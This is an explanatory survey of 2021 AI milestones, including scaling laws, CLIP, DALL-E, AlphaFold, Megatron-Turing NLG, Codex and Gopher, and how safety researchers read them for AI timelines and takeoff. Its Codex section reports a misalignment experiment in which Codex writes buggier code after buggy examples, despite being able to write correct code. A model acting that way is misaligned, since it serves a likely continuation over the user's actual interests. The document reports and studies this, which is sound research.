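# AI capability milestones of 2021 and how safety researchers interpreted them

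## What safety researchers disagreed about when 2021 began

During 2021, AI developers in the United States, Britain and China released systems that could match pictures with captions, draw pictures from descriptions, write code and predict the shapes of proteins. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might cause great harm and how to prevent it, read these releases as evidence about how far larger models and more computation would advance AI, and how soon very powerful AI might arrive. Researchers call their estimates of when it might arrive "timelines".

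The argument among safety researchers had started with GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI described in May 2020.

### GPT-3

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. During training, the network processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and computes an error, called the loss. It then adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process on more text.

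The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. OpenAI's models chose among 50,257 tokens, so a network that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. One that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the network solely to reduce this loss, so it learns grammar, facts and arithmetic only so far as they help it predict the next token.

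GPT-3 has nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many parameters (175 billion). Developers had usually trained a general language model further on thousands of examples of each task they cared about. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped that step in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They wrote an instruction, usually followed by worked examples (typically 10 to 100), added a new question at the end, and had the model continue the text without any change to its parameters.

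Given examples, GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition correctly and 80% of three-digit additions. The next largest model in the same study, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions right and almost nothing harder. Memorization is a poor explanation, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions on the test. In another experiment, about 80 people per model tried to tell short machine-written news articles from human ones. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

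GPT-3's failures were just as odd. It could not spell a word backwards, did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to take on a task from a few examples. The ability appeared in GPT-3 after OpenAI added parameters and text, with no new mechanism for learning from examples. Researchers disagreed because further increases in size might produce other new abilities.

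### The scaling law and the compute rule

OpenAI had reason to expect some improvement. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many language models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and fitted a formula to the results. For a model with N parameters and ample training data, the loss is

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

where Nc is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. Put in 1.5 billion parameters and the predicted loss is about 2.30. Put in 15 billion and it is about 1.93. Any tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which is a fall of 16%. Doubling the model takes off only 5%, and halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large.

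Both optimists and pessimists could cite this curve, which had no visible bend but steeply diminishing returns. Nobody could tell from it which abilities would come with the next 16% drop in loss. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, just as smooth economic growth hides particular inventions.

Size costs computation. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and there is a handy rule for it:

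training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a network performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations; Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³. For a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token, the rule counts only the parameters in use, so a model with a huge total parameter count can require a modest amount of computation.

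Kaplan and colleagues also advised that, with ten times the compute, developers should make the model about five times larger and the data only about twice as large (advice that DeepMind researchers corrected in 2022). Under their formulas, however, data would grow so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually drop below what that much data allows. The scaling law therefore had to fail at or before the point where the two predictions crossed, which they put at around a trillion parameters and 9 × 10²³ operations, with an error of perhaps ten times either way. GPT-3 arrived four months later with about a third of that compute, and its loss was still close to the predicted trend. But anyone planning a larger model in 2021 was approaching the scale at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the law to fail.

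### Three views of what came next

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, took the boldest view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour by training larger versions on more varied data, without having to discover any further ingredient of intelligence.

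Gwern's argument concerns what a network still has to learn as its loss falls. It first learns how common each letter is, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. These are easy to learn and reduce the loss quickly, while later, harder lessons reduce it only slightly. Readers would easily notice whether a model always chose correctly between "he" and "she" or merely guessed, yet Gwern put the difference in loss at less than 0.02 bits per character, on a task where random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or of what happens to ice cream in a freezer, reduces the loss even less. A model may therefore learn to reason during the last small improvements, and its abilities may keep growing even as returns in loss diminish.

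This is a good answer to the pessimistic reading of the curve but is weaker as a forecast. It shows that a near-perfect predictor of human text would have to be very capable, but not that any feasible training run could produce one. Gwern conceded that there might be too little text in the world, or that networks might use their growing capacity to store facts. Gwern had also suspected that the curves were already starting to bend, and was swayed when GPT-3 showed that they were not. GPT-3 had cost only a few million dollars by Gwern's estimate, which left room for models a hundred or a thousand times as expensive. Yet by late October 2020 Gwern could find no other "dense" model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) above 17 billion parameters. Gwern wrote that whether more organisations joined in would be a critical indicator.

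*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used a method called "biological anchors", which takes the human brain as a guide to how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. She weighed six estimates, ranging from the computation one brain performs between birth and age 32 to all the computation nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. In her model, the probability of transformative AI reached 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

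The date is less certain than it looks. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the lifetime estimate centres on about 10²⁸ operations, some 30,000 times GPT-3's total, and the evolution estimate on 10⁴¹. Three estimates in between carry 65% of the weight, and they differ mainly in how long it takes to tell whether a change in a system's behaviour was an improvement. This is immediate when the task is predicting a word but might take months when it is running a research project. Training would require around 10³² operations if quick tasks are enough, and around 10³⁷ if slow ones are needed. Cotra regarded this as her largest source of uncertainty, and the events of 2020 did little to resolve it.

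Cotra also warned that her numbers were in flux and that Open Philanthropy did not endorse them as an institution. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, where she moved her forecast earlier, Cotra (2022) recalled having given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. People who expected it sooner could still use the framework. One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* called it the best thing ever written on the subject but argued that the compute requirement should be substantially lower.

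Some researchers expected scaling alone to stop producing gains. Yonatan Bisk and other language researchers had argued in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Part of their evidence was that a recent doubling in model size had gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. GPT-3 weakened this evidence by scoring 76% without examples, when the previous best was 68%. It did less to weaken their broader claim that a system trained only on text lacks experience of the world the text is about.

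Brown and colleagues partly agreed. They expected pure prediction to hit limits, because the training treats every token as equally important and because useful assistants may need to pursue goals as well as predict. They suggested learning from human judgements, training by trial and error with rewards, and adding images. They were far from saying that new ideas were needed everywhere, but they did not endorse the strong scaling hypothesis either. Gwern described DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, as holding a similar middle position, in which large networks matter but researchers must still invent the right algorithms one by one, somewhat as if rebuilding the brain in parts. DeepMind, a competitor to OpenAI, might have described its position differently.

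People close to the work, at least, tended to expect language models to keep improving with size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report from February, described several participants as optimistic that the gains would continue well beyond GPT-3's size.

### What the year's releases might settle

It was not yet clear whether the method worked beyond text. Kaplan and colleagues had guessed that similar scaling laws would hold for images, audio and video but had not checked, and by the end of 2020 *The Scaling Hypothesis* could cite some promising image networks. Success in other domains would support Gwern's case only to the extent that the same simple method produced it. A system that relied heavily on expert design for one problem would fit the view Gwern attributed to DeepMind at least as well as Gwern's own.

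Safety researchers disagreed about whether gains would continue as models grew. Another point on the loss curve would have helped, but the disagreement was mainly about abilities. To study those, researchers needed to run the same tests on families of models, from small to large.

Researchers disagreed about whether larger models would become safer. A lower loss means a model matches human writing more closely, including its falsehoods and prejudice. The evidence from GPT-3 was limited and mixed. On a test of gender and occupations, Brown and colleagues found that the largest model was the most accurate, though it scored only 64%. The same model also wrote the fake news that people found hardest to spot.

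Researchers disagreed about whether AI would speed up AI research. Cotra's forecast assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. Programs that write good code might speed up that progress and bring the forecast date closer. They might also make "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, more sudden.

The releases themselves, in order:

| Date (2021) | System | Developer | What it was |
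|---|---|---|---|
| January | CLIP | OpenAI | Network that matches images with captions |
| January | DALL-E | OpenAI | Network that draws images from a written description |
| June | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Text and image model; mixture of experts with 1.75 trillion parameters |
| June | GitHub Copilot (preview) | GitHub and OpenAI | Assistant that suggests code as a programmer types |
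| July | Codex (paper) | OpenAI | Language model for writing code; a version of it powered Copilot |
| July | AlphaFold database | DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute | Free public collection of predicted protein structures |
| October | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Dense language model with 530 billion parameters |
| December | Gopher | DeepMind | Dense language model with 280 billion parameters |

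## Single systems: CLIP, DALL-E, AlphaFold, Wu Dao 2.0 and Megatron-Turing NLG

DALL-E, AlphaFold, Wu Dao 2.0 and Megatron-Turing NLG each reached the public as a single best system, so readers could see what it did but had to guess how its abilities depended on its size. CLIP is a partial exception, because OpenAI trained eight versions and reported how their errors fell as the models grew.

### CLIP

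Most image classifiers of the time learned a fixed list of categories from photographs that people had labelled. ImageNet, the standard test, has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million labelled photographs. To add a category, developers had to collect and label new examples.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million captioned images from the internet and used them to train two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction. At each step, the training program takes 32,768 pairs and measures the angle between every image vector and every caption vector, more than a billion combinations. It then adjusts both networks so that the vectors of matching pairs point in more similar directions and those of mismatched pairs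 point in less similar ones.

To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP selects the caption whose vector is closest to the photograph's. The user can add a category by writing another caption. The best version classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly without training on any of its labelled examples. That matched ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on all of them, though the best specialised system scored 88.4%. The earlier attempt that Radford and colleagues used for comparison scored 11.5%.

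CLIP's accuracy depended on the wording of the captions. "A photo of a crane" worked better than "crane" alone, and averaging over 80 wordings added another 3.5 points. CLIP was weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and judging the distance to the nearest car, though an untrained person can do several of these tasks easily.

CLIP lost unusually little accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are much less accurate on sketches, video frames or oddly posed objects than on ImageNet itself, and CLIP reduced this gap by up to 75%. When Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to ImageNet's labelled examples, its ImageNet score rose by 9.2 points, equivalent to about three years of progress in the field, while its average score on the unfamiliar pictures fell slightly. A high score on one benchmark could therefore be a poor guide to general ability, which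 is a problem for forecasts of AI progress that rely on benchmarks.

Five of the eight versions shared a basic design and spanned a 44-fold range of compute. As compute increased, their average error over 39 tests fell predictably along a straight line on logarithmic scales, much as the loss of language models had. Results on single tests were far noisier and harder to predict, as they had been for language models. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether the noise was chance variation between training runs or whether some abilities actually got worse at some points as compute increased.

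Gwern's newsletter, *January 2021 News* (2021), called CLIP and DALL-E "further blessings of scale". Gwern was also struck by how much people were doing with the smallest CLIP model, the only one OpenAI had released by then. They were using it to search image collections, find mislabelled pictures and steer other networks' output to match a written description, and Gwern wondered how many uses remained to be found. Developers may therefore release a system without knowing most of what it can do.

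CLIP supports the view that simple methods improve with scale, but researchers still had to find the right simple method. OpenAI first trained a network to predict captions word by word, which is close to GPT-3's method. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a cruder network that predicted which words a caption contained, in any order. Matching whole captions to images was four times more efficient than the cruder network. Gwern asked why prediction works so well in one setting and matching in another, and had no answer.

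### DALL-E

DALL-E stayed much closer to GPT-3's method of predicting the next token. OpenAI had already applied that method to pictures in Image GPT, which treated each pixel as a token. That way, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 65,536 tokens, and the network uses much of its capacity on fine texture.

In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate network to compress pictures. It reduces each picture to a grid of 32 by 32 cells and assigns each cell one of 8,192 codes, so the picture becomes 1,024 tokens. Each token takes 13 bits, which makes a whole picture about 1.7 kilobytes. The network can turn the codes back into pixels, with some loss of detail in things like fur and shop signs.

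OpenAI then placed up to 256 caption tokens before the 1,024 image tokens and trained a 12-billion-parameter network on 250 million captioned pictures to predict the combined sequence. To draw a picture, the network starts from a caption and generates the image tokens one at a time, which is slow. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, generating one picture this way can take 30 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), and doubling the number of cells along each side of the image grid quadruples the number of tokens.

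Human judges compared DALL-E's images with those of DF-GAN, an earlier system that had trained on the dataset used for the test. They found DALL-E's image more realistic 90% of the time and a better match for the caption 93% of the time. However, CLIP had selected each DALL-E image as the best of 512 attempts, so the result doesn't reflect DALL-E alone, and a single sample would have been worse.

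DALL-E could also draw a tapir made of accordion, or redraw a picture of a cat as a sketch, though Ramesh and colleagues acknowledged that it did so with "varying degrees of reliability". Redrawing a picture in another style had previously required a custom system. DALL-E acquired the ability after learning only to continue sequences, much as GPT-3 had acquired arithmetic.

On LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, the person who shared the announcement thought DALL-E was cool but not very surprising after GPT-3 and Image GPT, and wanted to see a bigger version to learn how much size helped. OpenAI's paper did not isolate the effect of size, because the amount of training data changed too. Its preliminary experiments used models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and 3.3 million captioned pictures, and the final model was ten times larger and used about 75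 times as many pictures. Others on the forum were more impressed. Earlier systems had depicted little more than an object and a background, such as a zebra in a field, while DALL-E could often handle position, viewpoint, materials and lettering.

The forum's readers also disagreed about whether pictures bring general AI closer. One argued that text already contains everything needed to capture intelligent thought, since deafblind people grow up intellectually capable. Another replied that deafblind people can still build a model of the physical world from touch, smell and balance, and that evolution may have equipped their brains with ideas such as cause and object. A defender of text might concede the point, since the example shows only that people can do without sight and hearing, not that a network can do without everything except text.

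A more practical argument was that pictures could provide more training data if good text was running out. DALL-E's 250 million pictures come to 256 billion image tokens, nearly as many as GPT-3 had trained on. Sceptics answered that a model learns far less from a megabyte of pixels than from a megabyte of text. DALL-E did not test this, because OpenAI never measured whether learning to draw had made the network better at reasoning.

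### The AlphaFold database

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which groups predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group.

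In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free public database of AlphaFold's predictions, with more than 360,000 structures from 21 species. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango et al., 2021) describes it. The database covered 98.5% of human proteins, but that figure slightly overstates the system's achievement because a prediction may be poor. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for every residue. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reports confident predictions for 58% of human residues, meaning that the backbone is generally right, including 36% with very high confidence. Decades of experiments had determined structures for 17% of human residues.

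Much of the remainder may be disordered, with no fixed shape to predict. One earlier estimate put the disordered share of residues in human proteins between 37% and 50%. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, an independent study, found that AlphaFold gave its lowest confidence to 78% of the residues that other methods classed as disordered. By that study's broader definition, AlphaFold raised structural coverage of the human proteome from 48% to 76%. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that the database had grown to include predictions for over 214 million sequences by 2023.

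AlphaFold's design builds in knowledge about proteins. The program first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. Positions that change together over evolution are often in contact, so the alignment holds clues about the protein's shape. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of residues, and passes information between them. It updates the pairs in triangles because the distances between three points must satisfy the triangle inequality (A to C cannot be longer than A to B plus B to C). A final module places each residue in three dimensions, and the program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

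AlphaFold's training run was small, using 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. If every core had run at peak speed, the total would have been about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, around a fortieth of the total for training GPT-3. Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy.

This evidence supports specialised design and fits the view Gwern had attributed to DeepMind, that scale alone is not enough. But AlphaFold also learned to place hydrogen bonds without a hand-written rule for them, and it improved by training on its own confident predictions for some 350,000 sequences whose structures nobody had determined. It depended on enormous sequence databases too. When DeepMind removed the two largest collections of sequences from environmental samples, accuracy on the contest proteins fell by 6.1 points out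 of 100, though removing either one alone lowered it by less than a point.

AlphaFold offers little support for scaling in the sense of training a plain network with more compute. It doesn't refute scaling either, because DeepMind did not compare AlphaFold with a plain network that had a hundred times the compute. Known protein structures were scarce, and built-in geometry let the network learn more from each one. The same effort might have helped less in a field where data was as plentiful as text on the internet.

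Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a different lesson in a September 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI that January. Yudkowsky emphasized the jump from the first AlphaFold, a curiosity by comparison, to the second, which was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding structures. DeepMind had made that jump, he argued, by combining many ideas that existed separately. He thought a powerful general AI might arrive in the same way, before any weaker version had a proportionate effect on the world.

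Christiano expected AI to become useful more smoothly. He thought jumps were more likely in areas where people had spent little, and that companies would be spending enormous sums on general AI by the time it was close. Protein structure is an awkward case for both him and Yudkowsky. Scientists had worked on it for over 50 years, so the field was not neglected, though few groups could match DeepMind's engineering. Since early 2019, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given better than 80% odds of a breakthrough by 2031, so they expected one but were probably surprised by the date. Yudkowsky also granted that AlphaFold had so far changed little outside the laboratory, because designing a vaccine was already quick and the delay came from the approval process.

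### Wu Dao 2.0

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 at a conference in June 2021. The widely repeated figure was its 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI had written papers on how it trained and tested CLIP and DALL-E, but the academy did not release one for the full Wu Dao 2.0 model with its announcement.

Without such a paper, the parameter count means little, because Wu Dao 2.0 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. If it used 1% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would do about as much computation per token as a dense model with 17.5 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. Outsiders could not tell from the parameter count what share was used or how many tokens the model was trained on.

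Wu Dao 2.0 was not the first model of its scale. In January, Google researchers had described Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 1.57 trillion parameters. Gwern judged in *January 2021 News* that the approach was scaling stably but starting to show its limits. The developers of Megatron-Turing NLG later wrote that it was unclear whether mixture-of-experts models use their parameters as efficiently as dense ones or generalise as well. They had a rival product to promote, but the doubt was reasonable. At least one LessWrong reader shared it, remarking that the parameter count was meaningful for a dense model but not for Wu Dao.

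Wu Dao 2.0 was relevant to Gwern's question of whether other organisations would join OpenAI in building very large models, because it showed that a Chinese institute wanted to. A few months later, Yuan 1.0 provided firmer evidence that a Chinese organisation could. Developers at the Chinese company Inspur published a paper on the model, a dense language model with 245 billion parameters.

### Megatron-Turing NLG

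In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense language model three times the size of GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) devotes much of its length to the training infrastructure. Training takes 20 bytes of memory per parameter, so 530 billion parameters need over 10 terabytes, far more than the 80 gigabytes on each Nvidia GPU. The developers divided the network's layers into 35 groups and split each group across 8 GPUs, so one copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs. They then ran several copies in parallel on different text. At the speeds they reported, training on 270 billion tokens would take roughly five to seven weeks, depending on the number of GPUs.

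Training Megatron-Turing NLG took about 8.6 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 530 billion × 270 billion), 2.7 times GPT-3's total. A LessWrong reader estimated 3.7 times from the speed of the GPUs and suspected that compute was growing slightly faster than model size. The estimates probably differ because developers of large models often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again, which raises the work to eight operations per parameter per token. When both models are counted the same way, compute grew slightly less than size, because Megatron-Turing NLG trained on fewer tokens than GPT-3.

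Either way, the run came very close to the 9 × 10²³ operations around which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their scaling law to fail. It could have been a useful test of that prediction, but Smith and colleagues reported the loss of one model on their own mixture of text (1.85 at the end of training), which can't be compared with a curve fitted to other text.

They did report test scores next to GPT-3's, in percent:

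| Test | GPT-3, no examples | Megatron-Turing, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | Megatron-Turing, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 60.5 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| RACE-h (school reading exams) | 45.5 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
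| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.9 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| PiQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| ANLI, round 2 (does one sentence imply another) | 35.4 | 36.6 | 34.0 | 39.6 |

Most gains are between one and three points. The exception is BoolQ without examples, where the gain is almost 18 points. GPT-3's score rose by most of that difference when it was given a single example, which suggests that the question format had been lowering its score. On most of these tests, models trained specifically for the task still scored about 90%. Even the modest gains over GPT-3 are not all due to size, because the training text also differed, and Smith and colleagues thought their careful selection of it was a key reason for the model's success.

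The scaling law implied small gains, since tripling the parameters should cut the loss by about 8%. Some LessWrong readers took the scores as a sign that scaling was still working, and one thought even a one-point difference could be noticeable in the quality of a model's writing. The person who had estimated the compute was less excited. To them, the model seemed to be a showcase for Nvidia's hardware that also gave Microsoft a modestly better language model. A later account by Smith and colleagues, which discusses memory and GPUs at length, is consistent with that view.

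Another reader saw evidence that growth was slowing and, on parameter counts, had the stronger argument. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which came out 15 months earlier, but the next 17 months brought only a threefold increase. Someone objected that GPT-3 was far above the trend and that the pandemic had probably delayed its successors. The reply was that even the trend before GPT-3 had been steeper than this.

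Parameter counts turned out to be a poor focus for debate, though. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on about half a token of text per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. When a LessWrong reader asked whether too little text was holding such models back, another replied that compute was the real constraint and that there was already more text than anyone could afford to use. That view followed from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and was reasonable in October 2021. DeepMind's correction the following year implied that Microsoft and Nvidia would have got a better model for the same money by making it much smaller and training it on far more text.

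## Comparisons across model sizes: Codex and Gopher

Megatron-Turing NLG differed from GPT-3 in its training text as well as its size, so nobody could say how much of its modest lead came from size. Developers can separate the two effects by training a family of models that differ in size but share the same data and nearly the same design. If the largest model in a family beats the smallest, differences in training text cannot be the reason. Results at several sizes also show whether an ability grows steadily, appears only in the larger models, or declines. OpenAI published results for such a family, Codex, in July 2021, and DeepMind did the same for Gopher in December.

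### Codex and the HumanEval test

Codex is a family of language models that write Python code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) started from GPT-3-type models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them on a further 100 billion tokens. The code came from 54 million public projects on GitHub. After removing files that looked machine-generated, OpenAI had 159 gigabytes of Python. To the researchers' surprise, models first trained on ordinary text learned faster but ended up no better at code than models trained from scratch.

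Researchers had often graded machine-written code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did, so they graded programs by running them instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems. Each describes a function to write and includes tests the function must pass, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones.

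They reported results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they generated n attempts, counted the number c that passed every check, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10, and 56 of them use only the 8 failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. (A simpler estimate, 1 − 0.8³, gives 0.49, and on average it comes out too low.) Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem and averaged the result over all the problems.

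With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8%. GPT-3 solved 0%, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that had seen some GitHub code in training, solved 11.4%. Within the Codex family, the score rose with size:

| Codex parameters | Problems solved with one attempt |
|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% |
| 42 million | 5.1% |
| 85 million | 8.2% |
| 300 million | 13.2% |
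| 679 million | 16.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% |

From 42 million parameters upwards, each doubling of Codex's size added about three percentage points to the share of HumanEval problems it solved in one attempt, with no sudden jump. Its loss on unseen code also fell steadily, by about 9% per doubling, compared with 5% for general text in the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. Training data mattered a great deal too, since the smallest Codex solved a few problems and a general-text model a thousand times its size solved none.

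With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. One of the harder problems, which asks for a program that undoes a simple cipher, shows why repetition helps so much. A single attempt by the largest Codex had a 0.5% chance of being right, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is about 39%. Someone still has to find the right one, and a programmer who wants a quick suggestion rarely has a full set of tests ready. Chen and colleagues tried choosing without tests, by taking the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. With Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, this method solved 44.5% of problems, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt and 77.5% when tests were used to select the attempt.

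Codex was poor at combining steps. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting to lower case or removing every third character, and asked for programs that performed several in a row. Each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such steps can chain ten. The researchers reported this result only for the largest model, so we can't tell from it whether size helped. If it did, even modest gains in reliability would matter, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete ten steps about 35% of the time, while one at 50% would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

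### The misalignment test

Chen and colleagues also tested Codex for misalignment. They call a model misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can give the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. They call a model that lacks the ability incompetent instead.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested how Codex responds to buggy examples in its prompt. The researchers wrote solutions to 30 HumanEval problems, each with one subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. They then gave Codex 158 tasks and placed three solved examples before each. The examples were all correct in one version and all subtly buggy in another. The researchers also tried giving no examples, and adding a comment that told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

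Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. This would be expected, because Codex was trained to predict likely continuations and buggy code on GitHub tends to come with more buggy code. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and probably get worse, as developers added parameters, data and training time.

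The experiment supports some parts of the definition better than others. It showed that Codex could write better code, because Codex did so when given correct examples. Chen and colleagues only assumed that it could tell what the user wanted, because they thought a little further training would easily teach it to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether Codex had done worse just because the input was unusual, but thought this unlikely to explain much, since code on GitHub contains many bugs like the ones they had planted.

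The trend with size also needs careful interpretation, because the gap in points would widen even if buggy examples reduced every model's correct answers by the same proportion. A model that solves 2% of problems can lose at most two points, while one that solves 28% can lose many more.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter* in a personal capacity, really liked the experiment. Shah thought it captured what researchers expect of dangerously misaligned AI, which would "know" how to do what people want but not be "motivated" to do it. Shah suggested the gap grew because larger models are better at picking up the link between earlier bugs and later ones.

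A reader of the newsletter objected that this language attributes goals to Codex. In the reader's view, such a model simulates whatever process might have produced the text so far. If the text looks like a careless programmer's work, more careless code is the right continuation, and the model is doing what its developers trained it to do. People who get good results from GPT-3 have learned to write prompts with this in mind.

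Shah replied that a system should be judged by whether it solves the user's problem, regardless of what it was trained to do. Otherwise nobody could call a system misaligned for exploiting a badly written reward, since that system is also doing what its training rewarded. Shah also denied assuming that Codex had goals. Saying that Codex was not motivated to help does not imply that it was motivated to do something else, just as one can say that Google Maps "knows" about traffic without thinking of it as an agent.

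The reader accepted most of this and went on to discuss with Shah what larger models would be like. The reader saw some promise in a system with no motivation, because it wouldn't be motivated to do harm and people could redirect it by changing the prompt. The reader thought people probably shouldn't trust larger models if they came to pursue goals of their own. Shah's best guess was that a system capable enough to be dangerous should be motivated to help. The Codex experiment can't show which view is right, but it does give a reason to doubt that greater capability alone makes a model more helpful, as Shah and the reader agreed.

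### Gopher

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, the largest of which is Gopher. DeepMind trained each model on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages, books, news and code, and tested the family on 152 tasks.

Gopher beat the best of the smaller models by a relative margin of more than 25% on 79 tasks and by a smaller margin on 57. A rise from 40% to 50%, for example, is a relative gain of 25%. Gopher did no better or did worse on the other 16 tasks. The largest gains were in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities, where more knowledge can greatly improve a model's performance.

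Size helped much less with logic, mathematics and common sense. Gopher did worse than smaller models on high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. The smaller models had already done fairly well on common sense, which left less room to improve. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

A fact-checking test showed a similar pattern. Larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from claims with too little evidence. Rae and colleagues inferred that the larger models had learned more facts without gaining a deeper understanding of misinformation.

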